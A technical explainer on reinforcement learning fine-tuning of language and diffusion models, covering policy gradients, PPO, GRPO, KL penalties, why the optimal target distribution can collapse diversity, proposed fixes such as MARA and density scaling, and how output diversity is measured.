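# Reward fitting, diversity and stability in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of generative models

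## How a pretrained generator is trained on a reward

A generative model is a probability distribution over outputs. Given a prompt $c$, such as a question or a caption, a language model assigns a probability to every possible text, and an image model does the same for images. Generating means drawing a sample $x$ from $p(x \mid c)$. Pretraining fits this distribution to a large collection of text or images, so the model learns to produce what the data contain, in roughly the same proportions. Pretraining does not specifically aim for correct answers or attractive images.

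Reinforcement learning fine-tuning further changes the output distribution of a pretrained model. The model generates outputs, a scoring rule assigns each one a number (the reward), and a parameter update makes high-scoring outputs more probable. A frozen copy of the pretrained model serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the copy being trained is the policy, $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$. This method requires a way to score outputs but no examples of correct ones. The drawback is that training favors whatever the score actually measures.

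### Generation as a sequence of decisions

Both kinds of model produce their output in steps. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. A diffusion model starts from an array of Gaussian noise, $x_T$, and turns it into a clean image, $x_0$, over $T$ denoising steps. At each step it draws $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian. The network computes the mean from $x_t$ and the prompt, and the sampler sets the variance in advance.

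Both generators can be described as Markov decision processes, the standard framework in reinforcement learning. In a Markov decision process, an agent in some state takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward.

| | Language model | Diffusion or flow model |
|---|---|---|
| State | the prompt and the tokens so far | the prompt, the step number and the noisy image $x_t$ |
| Action | the next token | the slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$ |
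| Policy | a probability for each token in the vocabulary | a Gaussian density over the next image |
| Reward | a score for the finished text | a score for the finished image $x_0$ |

This reformulation avoids computing the probability of a finished image, which is an intractable integral over every noisy path that could have led to it. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the probability of a single denoising step is a Gaussian density, so it and its gradient can be computed exactly.

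In both columns the reward is terminal, meaning it is zero at every step but the last. With text, typically only the final token receives a reward, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). With images, the reward comes at the end because a half-denoised image generally holds too little clean visual information for an image scorer to judge, as Yue, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain in *Know Your Step*. All steps in a trajectory, useful or harmful, therefore share one score unless the training uses dense rewards, which score steps separately.

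### Where the reward comes from

Some rewards are simple computations. For example, Black and colleagues rewarded images for compressing to a small JPEG file, or to a large one. File size is a useful test case because captions rarely mention it, so users can't request it in a prompt.

Most image rewards are learned scorers. The Aesthetic Score comes from a small linear model that LAION, an open-dataset organisation, fitted to 176,000 human ratings between 1 and 10. The model's only input is a CLIP embedding of the image (CLIP is a network that places images and captions in a common vector space), so the score doesn't depend on the prompt. PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 (Human Preference Score, version 2) use both the image and the prompt, and are trained to imitate human judgements of images made for a given prompt. PickScore, for instance, was trained on people's choices between pairs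 of images. Preference models for text work in the same way. Annotators choose the better of two answers to a prompt, and a language model that outputs a single number is trained to score the preferred answer higher.

When a task has a right answer, a program can check for it. A solution to a mathematics problem gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. Rewards can also give partial credit. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) rewards an image model for drawing the requested number of objects with $r = 1 - |N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|/N_{\text{ref}}$, so drawing three giraffes when the prompt asked for four gets 0.75. For text inside images, it divides the number of character edits needed to reach the requested text by that text's length and subtracts the result from 1, with a minimum reward of zero. These formulas are simple rules, but the giraffe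 count comes from an object detector, which is a learned model and can be wrong.

One of the rewards that Black and colleagues tried is even harder to classify as a check or a scorer. A vision-language model described each image, and the reward was the similarity between that description and the original prompt.

### The policy gradient

The quantity to raise is the expected reward, $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,c)]$. The difficulty is that $\theta$ does not appear in the reward at all, only in the distribution of the samples. The policy gradient gets around this with one identity, $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, which turns the gradient of an average into an average of gradients. Since the log-probability of a trajectory is a sum over its steps, the result for a diffusion model is

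$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\Big[ r(x_0,c) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) \Big].$$

For a language model, the sum runs over tokens instead. Training then consists of generating samples, scoring them, and shifting the probability of every step in a trajectory in proportion to the trajectory's score. The update uses only the reward's value, so the reward need not be differentiable. It can come from an object detector, a file size or a human clicking a button.

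Raw rewards make this gradient estimate noisy. If every score lies between 20 and 23, every sample raises its own probability, and only the small differences between scores show which outputs are better. Subtracting a baseline, which can be any number that does not depend on the sampled output, leaves the average gradient unchanged and can greatly reduce the noise. If the baseline is the average reward expected for the prompt, the difference is the advantage $A$, which measures how much better the output did than that average.

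There is also a question of economy, because generating and scoring samples is expensive and trainers want several updates from each batch. After the first update, though, the samples come from an old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The correction is to weight each step by the probability ratio

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. The correction becomes unreliable once the two policies differ by much. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017, therefore maximises a clipped version,

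$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a good output with $A = 1$, the objective rises as the ratio goes from 1 to 1.2. Beyond 1.2 it is flat, so making the step more probable in this round brings no further gain. For a bad output, the objective is flat once the ratio falls below 0.8. If a ratio has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the gradient still pushes the ratio back. Black and colleagues needed a clip range of only 0.0001 for diffusion models, far below what is usual in other reinforcement learning tasks.

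### Group-relative advantages

PPO ordinarily gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that predicts the expected reward. For a large language model this is costly, since the critic is typically as big as the policy, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced an alternative without a critic, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy generates a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt, and the group supplies its own baseline:

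$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose four images for one prompt score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.224, so the advantages are roughly 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The update makes the first two images more probable and the last two less probable, using each image's advantage at all of its denoising steps.

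If the scores are instead 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47, the advantages are exactly the same. Dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the differences, so a group of images with nearly equal scores affects the update as strongly as one with a clear winner. When all the scores are equal, the advantages are zero and the scores have no effect on the update. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that this happens when every sample in the group solves a problem or none does, and its training procedure collects samples with nonzero advantages until they fill a batch.

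### The KL penalty

A policy that chases the reward alone can drift a long way from the pretrained model and lose abilities that the reward does not measure. The usual remedy is a cost for drifting. Its measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions $p$ and $q$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

the average, over samples from $p$, of how much more probable $p$ makes them than $q$ does. It is zero only when the two agree everywhere, and the order matters. The standard objective puts the policy first:

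$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,c)] \;-\; \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid c)\big).$$

With the KL divergence taken in this order, a policy that drops half of the reference model's probability and keeps the other half in its old proportions has a divergence of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. A policy that moves half of its probability onto outputs that had a total probability of one in a million under the reference model has one of about 6.2. The penalty is therefore much larger for producing outputs the reference model would almost never produce than for ceasing to produce outputs it often did. The objective has an exact maximiser, the target distribution, which reweights the reference model's probabilities by the exponentiated reward.

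For text, the KL divergence between whole outputs is exactly the sum of the expected divergences at each token. For images, computing the divergence again requires an intractable integral. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) proves that the divergence between the distributions of final images is at most the sum of the divergences at each denoising step, and penalises that sum. This penalty can be stricter than one on the final images alone, because it also applies when a policy takes different denoising steps to reach the same distribution of images.

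Clipping and the KL penalty both keep the policy near an earlier one, but the earlier policy differs. Clipping limits each update relative to the policy from the last sampling round. Because that policy changes as training proceeds, thousands of small clipped updates can add up to any distance. The KL penalty instead penalizes distance from the reference model, which stays fixed. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) writes the two as separate terms of the gradient, alongside the reward term, and shows that several methods for diffusion and flow models share this form.

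### From DDPO and DPOK to Flow-GRPO

For diffusion models the history starts in 2023, with two papers written at the same time. (Ying Fan and Kangwook Lee had used a policy gradient on diffusion models slightly earlier, but to match a data distribution more closely and not to raise a reward of the user's choosing.)

Black and colleagues called their method denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). In each round, it draws 256 samples from Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open text-to-image model, normalises rewards by a running mean and standard deviation for each prompt, and makes four clipped updates. They compared it with reward-weighted regression, which retrains the model on its own samples with its ordinary denoising loss, giving high-reward samples more weight. For the same number of reward evaluations, DDPO reached higher rewards on all three tasks, two on file size and one on the Aesthetic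 Score. DDPO has no KL penalty. To choose example images, the team looked for the last checkpoint before the images deteriorated.

DPOK, from Fan and colleagues, uses the same decision process, adds the per-step KL penalty, and uses ImageReward as the reward. Most of its experiments train on a single prompt, such as "A green colored rabbit". Training on 104 prompts from the MS-COCO caption dataset raised the mean ImageReward from 0.22 to 0.55, while the Aesthetic Score barely changed (5.39 to 5.43).

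Black and colleagues report that DDPO, without any KL penalty, beat DPOK on all four of DPOK's main prompts. They took DPOK's results from its paper and used different hyperparameters, so the comparison provides little evidence about the penalty itself. On one of the prompts, "four wolves in the park", the DDPO model's Aesthetic Score had begun to fall within 25,000 reward evaluations.

Newer image generators are mostly flow models, which lack the random sampling steps that both methods need. A flow model learns a velocity field $v_\theta(x_t, t)$, the direction in which a noisy image should move, and generates by following the ordinary differential equation $dx_t = v_\theta\,dt$ from noise at $t=1$ to an image at $t=0$. The starting noise determines every later step, so the steps have no usable probability density. There is therefore no ratio to clip, and the only exploration comes from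 varying the starting noise.

Flow-GRPO replaces the equation with a stochastic one:

$$dx_t = \Big( v_\theta(x_t,t) + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t,t)\big) \Big) dt + \sigma_t\, dw.$$

The last term adds fresh random noise $dw$ at strength $\sigma_t$. The expression $x_t + (1-t)v_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise in $x_t$, and because time runs backwards during generation, the added drift removes a little extra of it. This extra removal balances the fresh noise, so the distribution of images at every noise level is the same as under the deterministic equation (exactly in continuous time, approximately with a finite number of steps). Each discrete step is now a Gaussian with a known mean and variance, so the probability ratio can be computed and the per-step KL divergence reduces to a scaled squared distance between the policy's velocity and the reference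 model's.

Liu and colleagues then apply GRPO unchanged. They generate training samples in 10 denoising steps instead of the usual 40, which made training more than four times faster, and return to 40 steps for final use. Training raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on GenEval, a benchmark of prompts about object counts, colours and positions, from 63% to 95%. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) later proposed training flow models without the stochastic conversion, though *AdaGRPO* (2026) still builds on the same clipped objective with its KL term.

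### What a reward curve leaves open

The GenEval score measures how high the reward goes, but the experiments in *Flow-GRPO* show that models with the same score can differ in image quality. The model reached 95% both with and without the KL penalty. On a separate set of general prompts, however, an automatic measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and only to 4.01 with it.

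Dropping the penalty can also make the outputs less varied. When PickScore was the reward, training without the penalty gave a slightly higher reward (23.41 against 23.31) and did not lower the quality measures, perhaps because they overlap with PickScore. But different random seeds then produced nearly identical images. An average of per-image scores does not reveal this loss of variety, because each image may be fine on its own.

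Testing whether the gain carries over to new inputs requires separate test sets. The GenEval-trained model improved from 64% to 90% on object classes absent from its training prompts. After training on counts of two to four, it drew five or six objects correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%, which shows some transfer but is still far below 95%.

Sampling noise also affected the stability of training in the same experiments. With the reward function and the objective unchanged, too little noise slowed the rise of the reward, and too much degraded the images until the reward was zero and the run failed.

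## The output distribution that the reward objective asks for

The KL-penalised objective has exactly one best policy, and a few lines of algebra are enough to write it down. For a fixed prompt, let

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big),$$

where the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(x) = \beta\log\pi^*(x) - \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(x) + \beta\log Z$. When this expression replaces the reward in the objective, the reference terms cancel and leave

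$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; \beta\log Z \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ is the same for every policy. The divergence on the right is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the target distribution.

Sampling from $\pi^*$ directly is impractical, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible text or image. Comparing two outputs is easy, though, since $Z$ cancels:

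$$\log\frac{\pi^*(x_1)}{\pi^*(x_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_2)} + \frac{r(x_1)-r(x_2)}{\beta}.$$

The smaller β is, the more a given difference in reward counts against the proportions in the reference model.

In image models, the per-step penalty that DPOK introduced applies to the denoising steps, and training can't change the distribution of the starting noise $x_T$. The optimum therefore reweights the images reachable from each starting noise separately, in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_0 \mid x_T)\exp(r(x_0)/\beta)$. If the finished image hardly depends on the starting noise, this gives essentially the same distribution as the formula above. If it depends heavily on the starting noise, a noise that leads only to poor images is still drawn as often as it was before training.

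### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible outputs, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, so the most likely output has the lowest reward. At β = 0.1, the weights before normalisation are $0.6e^{8}$, $0.3e^{9}$ and $0.1e^{10}$, and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities in the table.

| | A | B | C | Mean reward |
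|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Target, β = 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Target, β = 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| Target, β = 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The target at β = 0.1 is more even than the reference model, so a weaker penalty does not always reduce variety. In this example, the reference model rarely produces the output with the highest reward, so as β falls, the reward at first offsets the reference model's uneven probabilities. The reward dominates only when β falls further. If the rewards were reversed, with 1.0 for A and 0.8 for C, the target at β = 0.1 would already assign probabilities of 0.83, 0.15 and 0.02 to A, B and C.

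By the log-ratio formula, two outputs are equally probable when the reward advantage of one equals β times the other's advantage in reference log-probability. For A and C this happens at $\beta = 0.2/\log 6 \approx 0.11$, with A more probable at larger β and C at smaller β.

Now let all three rewards be 1. The factor $\exp(1/\beta)$ is the same for each output, so it cancels in the normalization and the target is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at every β. If we add wrong answers with a reward of 0, a small β moves nearly all of their probability to the correct answers, which stay in the proportions 6 to 3 to 1. Weakening the penalty therefore makes correct answers more probable as a group without increasing the share of the unusual ones among them.

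### The argument that collapse is built in

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use these formulas to argue that a loss of diversity is the natural result of successful optimisation. (A mode is a region of high probability, and mode collapse is the concentration of a distribution on one or a few of them.) Their premises are:

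1. The penalised objective has one maximiser, $\pi^*$, whichever algorithm does the maximising.
2. Raising the objective is the same as lowering $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. A model that is flexible enough to represent $\pi^*$ and trains all the way to the optimum will therefore end up there.
3. A β of 0.001 is common. At that value a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds between two outputs by $e^{100}$, or more than $10^{43}$, so almost all of the target's probability sits on the top-scoring outputs.
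4. When every correct answer earns the same reward, the target keeps the reference model's proportions among them. If one correct answer was far more common than the others, it stays that way.

So the target distribution is often concentrated, and more compute or better data would only bring the policy closer to it. The team checked the formulas on a toy policy over 100 tokens with two high-reward regions. One region had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of about −4.05, and the other had a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of about −5.95. For these values, the formulas predict that the preferred region changes at β ≈ 0.13. The trained policy did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

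The algebra is correct, but it supports a somewhat weaker claim than the title suggests. A real run stops long before any odds reach $10^{43}$, so the target describes the direction of training, not the finished model. GRPO also has no fixed reward to put into the formula, because it divides each score by the group's standard deviation. When a group's scores are nearly equal, this division has the same effect as a much smaller β, and the effect changes as the policy changes. When rewards are equal, the formula explains why a rare correct answer stays rare, but not why training would make it rarer relative to the common one, since the target does not change their ratio.

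The preprint describes the targets that common settings tend to specify as "unimodal", while the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version describes them as targets "whose mass concentrates on a single high-reward region". The newer phrase is more accurate, because a distribution with 98% of its probability on one peak and 2% on another still has two peaks. The preprint also plays down the type of KL penalty as a cause, while the conference abstract lists it with the reward, the reference model and β as the four things that jointly define the target. The conference abstract adds a bolder claim, that the objective induces collapse regardless of the optimisation algorithm. This is true of the target but, for the reasons above, has not been established for every finite run.

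### Forward and reverse KL

A competing explanation is based on the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. If $p$ is the distribution to imitate, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)$ is the reverse divergence and $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi)$ is the forward one. Suppose $p$ has two separate peaks and $\pi$ has to be a single bell curve. Minimising the reverse divergence puts the curve over one peak, because the penalty is largest where $\pi$ has probability and $p$ has almost none. Minimising the forward divergence stretches the curve over both peaks, because the penalty is largest where $p$ has probability and $\pi$ has almost none. This is why reverse KL is called mode-seeking and forward KL mode-covering. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the narrowing of reasoning models to the mode-seeking property of reverse KL.

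The saying holds because a bell curve cannot fit two peaks. If $\pi$ can take any shape, both divergences reach zero at $\pi = p$. GX-Chen and colleagues show this with a freely adjustable distribution over separate categories, which reproduces all the peaks under either divergence. A large language model is much closer to this case than to a bell curve. In the three-output example, minimising reverse KL at β = 0.1 gives all three outputs a substantial share of the probability. At β = 0.02, minimising forward KL to the corresponding target would still put 98% on C.

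The derivation in *Beyond Mode Collapse* also depends on the target. Without a bonus for randomness, the target shrinks to a single point at the highest reward, so matching it in either direction gives a single output.

Whether to reverse the order in the penalty is a separate question. With $\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ as the cost, and with at least one top-reward output within the reference model's range, the maximiser is

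$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(x) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}{\Lambda - r(x)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the three outputs this gives 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48 at β = 0.1, and 0.06, 0.06 and 0.88 at β = 0.02. The same β doesn't mean the same strength under the two penalties, so the numbers are not a fair contest, but low-reward outputs do lose probability more slowly here than under an exponential. The target still concentrates as β falls, and with equal rewards it still keeps the reference proportions.

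GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that, for general rewards, the gradient of this objective is not a forward-KL gradient towards any fixed distribution. The textbook intuition that minimizing forward KL covers modes therefore doesn't apply to a forward-KL penalty.

### Possible outputs and useful ones

A KL penalty does guarantee something. An exponential is always positive, so every output that the reference model can produce remains possible under the target, as long as its reward is finite. The formula even gives a floor. Since $Z$ is at most $\exp(r_{\max}/\beta)$,

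$$\pi^*(x) \;\ge\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{r_{\max}-r(x)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The forward-KL target also assigns positive probability to the same outputs as the reference model. A proof that the penalty preserves the reference model's full range of outputs is therefore correct, and it does not contradict any part of the argument for collapse.

The floor can be very low. At β = 0.02, output A has a probability of 0.00027, so it appears about once in 3,700 draws from the target, although the reference model produced it more than half the time. At β = 0.001, an output with a reward 0.1 below the best has a floor of $e^{-100}$ times its reference probability, which is effectively zero. A correct answer can also remain very rare when all correct answers earn the same reward. If a model is right half the time and has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a particular elegant proof, removing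 all the wrong answers raises that chance to only two in a million. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target multimodal only if all high-reward outputs have high probability, which is much stricter than requiring a probability above zero.

### Extra reinforcement for frequent outputs

One of their own experiments suggests that the target distribution is not the only cause of collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to produce a random integer that is either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for any valid answer. The target keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Yet across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with the ordinary reward ended up producing only one of the numbers. In most of these runs, though apparently not all, that number was 1, which the base model already produced more often. The equal-reward formula cannot explain a run that settles on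 2, the less likely number under the base model.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a mechanism. They study expected reward without a penalty, for a policy that has one adjustable number for each outcome and converts these numbers into probabilities. Under exact gradient ascent, the ratio between outcomes $i$ and $j$ changes at the rate

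$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i A_i - p_j A_j,$$

where $A_i$ is the reward of $i$ minus the current average reward. The probabilities appear because a frequent outcome turns up in more samples and so contributes more updates. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one pulls ahead.

For example, suppose two correct answers start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and a wrong answer starts at 0.5. Under the equation, the correct answers have probabilities of about 0.82 and 0.17 by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 0.01. Their ratio has grown from 3:2 to nearly 5:1, although their rewards were equal throughout. The KL-penalised target would have kept the ratio at 3:2.

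Sinha and colleagues claim more than this. In their abstract, the log-ratio changes linearly with the reward difference, but their theorem gives a different rule. They also describe collapse as unavoidable even with equal rewards. But if every outcome earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the equation gives no drift. The drift requires some worse outcomes and slows as they disappear.

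They also state that the result holds with KL regularisation, as long as the objective remains expected reward. But adding a KL penalty changes the objective and pulls the ratio back towards its reference value. With a small β, this pull may be too weak to matter during a run. The equation also doesn't account for parameter sharing in a real network, where updating the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others.

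Finite sampling makes collapse worse. An answer with a probability of 0.01 is missing from 92% of groups of eight samples, and any reinforcement in those groups goes to other answers. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives this kind of explanation for language models, attributing collapse to two biases. Selection bias makes training more likely to reinforce correct answers that already have high probability, and reinforcement bias gives those answers larger updates. The proposed remedy, differential smoothing, changes the reward on correct answers to spread probability among them.

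This account is compatible with the one based on the target. When rewards are strongly unequal and β is small, the target itself is narrow. When rewards are equal, the target only preserves the reference model's imbalance, but the training dynamics can then increase it.

### Rewards that specify a broader target

If the target is too narrow, one option is to change the reward so that the same objective has a broader one. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The user sets a threshold τ for a good output. Among the good outputs in a batch, MARA picks as its anchor $z$ the one with the highest reference probability, and gives every good output $x$ the reward

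$$\bar r(x) = r(z) + \beta\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Outputs below the threshold keep their ordinary reward. For the rest, the bonus for being rare exactly cancels the low reference probability, so they all become equally likely in the target distribution. With τ = 0.9 in the three-output example, B is the anchor, and at β = 0.02 the target probabilities become 0.01, 0.50 and 0.50. This takes only a small correction, which lowers C's reward from 1.0 to 0.92 and leaves B's at 0.9.

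On the task with 1s and 2s, many MARA runs produced the two numbers about equally often while getting the format right. The other results are more modest. In a creative question-answering task with Qwen3-1.7B, the version with a reverse-KL penalty scored 15.42 on the training reward, against 14.80 for GRPO. It averaged 4.14 functionally distinct answers, against 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 before training, with standard errors of about 0.25. The forward-KL version averaged 4.62. But a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 before training to 0.186 with reverse KL and 0.193 with forward KL, no better than GRPO's 0.193.

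In a drug-design task, MARA found 4 to 12% more high-reward molecules than REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method for molecules, but they were not clearly more varied in their broader structure. On the project page, the team describes the results as better diversity with no loss in quality. That is a generous description of the figures for creative answers.

MARA equalises the probabilities of individual outputs, which for text are individual strings, so a solution with fifty phrasings gets fifty times the total probability of a solution with one. MARA also requires the reference probability of each complete output, which is available for text but intractable for finished images.

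Inverse probability scaling, the method from Sinha and colleagues, removes the extra reinforcement for frequent outcomes by dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability. Without a KL penalty, the stable distribution is proportional to the reward. For the three outputs, this gives probabilities of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37, whatever the reference model was. In practice, the method estimates probabilities from the sampled group. If 12 of 16 samples give one correct answer and 4 give another, the scaled rewards are 1.33 and 4. The average is 2, so GRPO now makes the common answer less likely and the rare one more likely.

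The gains were large on HypoSpace, a benchmark that measures how many of a problem's valid answers a model can find. Recovery rose from 16% with GRPO to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional structures, and from 10% to 61% on Boolean programs. The figure for causal graphs depends on the settings. With the same lower limit on the estimated probabilities, recovery was 44% with a group size of 16, 26% with 32 and 42% with 64, which is hard to explain as a smooth trade-off.

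The molecule results need more caution. Sinha and colleagues report 1,478 good molecules on one task where REINVENT found about one within 5,000 reward evaluations. In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments on a task with the same name and score threshold, REINVENT found its first 100 after about 1,430 evaluations. The set-ups may differ, but the REINVENT baseline in Sinha and colleagues' newer comparison looks unusually weak.

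Reward-proportional sampling also depends heavily on the rewards given to bad outputs. If 10,000 poor outputs each have a reward of 0.01, their combined probability is a hundred times that of a single perfect output with a reward of 1. The method works best when bad outputs get exactly zero reward, or when a KL penalty keeps most of them improbable.

Counting repeats fails for images, since two samples are almost never identical. Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, replace the count with a measure of crowding. A frozen network turns each output into a feature vector $y_i$, and the method divides the reward by

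$$\rho_i = \sum_{j=1}^{G} \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|y_i-y_j\|^2}{2h^2}\Big),$$

where the width $h$ sets how close two outputs must be to count as neighbours. In a navigation task with four equally good destinations, GRPO sent every trajectory to the same one. With density scaling, the shares were between 24% and 26%. The mean reward fell from 6.96 to 4.59, because GRPO had gathered its trajectories tightly around one peak while the intended distribution spreads out around all four. The team proves that dividing by the exact density leads to reward-proportional sampling, but does not claim a general convergence guarantee for the estimate.

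The text-to-image test freezes the image generator and trains only a language model that rewrites the prompts. With a reward that combined aesthetics and prompt alignment, density scaling raised the effective number of distinct images per prompt from 8.8 to 13.0 on MS-COCO captions, while the alignment score stayed at 0.24. CADS, which alters the sampling procedure and needs no reinforcement learning, reached 12.9 with a better alignment score of 0.26.

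The team also tried a reward of 1 for any image with an alignment above 0.2. Diversity rose from 9.5 to 20.1, but alignment fell from 0.26 to 0.22. This is expected from the target distribution, because an image that barely passes the threshold gets the same reward as one that matches the prompt well.

*TMPO* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains the image generator itself. Its method, Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization, generates 27 denoising trajectories per prompt from a branching tree. Within that group, it compares each trajectory's target share $q_i$, which is proportional to an exponential of the reward, with its current share $p_i$, which is proportional to its probability under the policy. The advantage is $\log q_i - \log p_i$, so training pushes up the probability of a trajectory that has too little for its reward. The target contains no reference-model term.

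With PickScore as the reward for the image model FLUX.1-dev, TMPO reached 24.28 and Flow-GRPO 24.21. The average distance between images for the same prompt was 0.214 before training, 0.209 with Flow-GRPO and 0.252 with TMPO. Replacing TMPO's tree with independent trajectories still gave 0.245, so the tree is not the main reason for the gain in variety.

The theoretical explanation is less convincing. Li and colleagues show that weighting the advantages by $q_i$ gives a forward KL divergence within the group, and they infer that the method covers all modes. But the policy still generates the trajectories, so a composition it no longer produces never enters a group. The probabilities $p_i$ are also a poor measure of how rare a composition is. The sampler fixes the variance of each denoising step, so for fresh samples they vary only with the size of the random noise at each step, and a common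 composition can have exactly the same value as a rare one.

Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), the method from *Beyond Mode Collapse*, applies a similar idea to language models. It keeps the GRPO objective and adds a squared penalty on the gap between the reward-based proportions and the policy's proportions within each group. On optimisation problems such as route planning, it raised solution quality, measured relative to a reference solver, from 40.1% to 43.9% for text and from 38.4% to 43.1% for images. The matching term alone scored 38.5% on the image version, almost the same as GRPO alone. These scores measure solution quality, not variety. During training, the DMPO policy had lower entropy, meaning less randomness in its choice of tokens, than the GRPO policy.

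## Loss of diversity and how it is measured

A set of outputs can vary in wording but not in meaning, or vary only because many of them are wrong. Each common measure of diversity captures some of these differences but not others, so the size of a reported loss of diversity depends heavily on the measure.

### What each measure counts

Policy entropy is the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the steps the policy takes. For a language model, it is zero when the next token is certain and highest when every token is equally likely. Training already computes these probabilities, so measuring entropy adds almost no computation. But entropy treats any two different strings as different outputs, so a model that picks evenly among fifty phrasings of one proof has higher entropy than a model that picks evenly among ten different proofs with one phrasing each.

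Measures of semantic variety compare the meanings of answers. One kind turns each answer into a vector with a text encoder and averages the distances between the vectors. Another counts distinct solutions, using a program or a judge model to decide which answers are equivalent. An encoder may place two answers close together because they share a topic, even if they recommend opposite things. A count of distinct solutions depends on how strict the judge is.

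If a program can check the answers, researchers can also compute entropy over the correct ones only. This excludes variety that comes from mistakes, but it requires enough correct samples and still counts rephrasings as different answers.

Image diversity is usually measured as the average distance between pairs of images made for the same prompt. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) passes both images through an image-recognition network and compares the network's activations at each position, so moving the same dog to the other side of the frame increases the distance. DreamSim reduces each whole image to one vector that combines the features of three image encoders (CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO), and it was tuned on human judgements of similarity.

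Sets of images can have the same average pairwise distance even if they contain different numbers of distinct images. Suppose a set of 40 images has 20 copies of one picture and 20 of another. Of the 780 pairs, 400 join different pictures, so the average distance is 51% of the distance between the two pictures. Forty different images, each at about half that distance from all the others, would have the same average. The Vendi score distinguishes these cases. To compute it, one builds a matrix of similarities between the images, scales its eigenvalues to sum to one, and takes the exponential of their entropy. The set with two repeated pictures scores exactly 2 if the pictures have zero similarity to each other.

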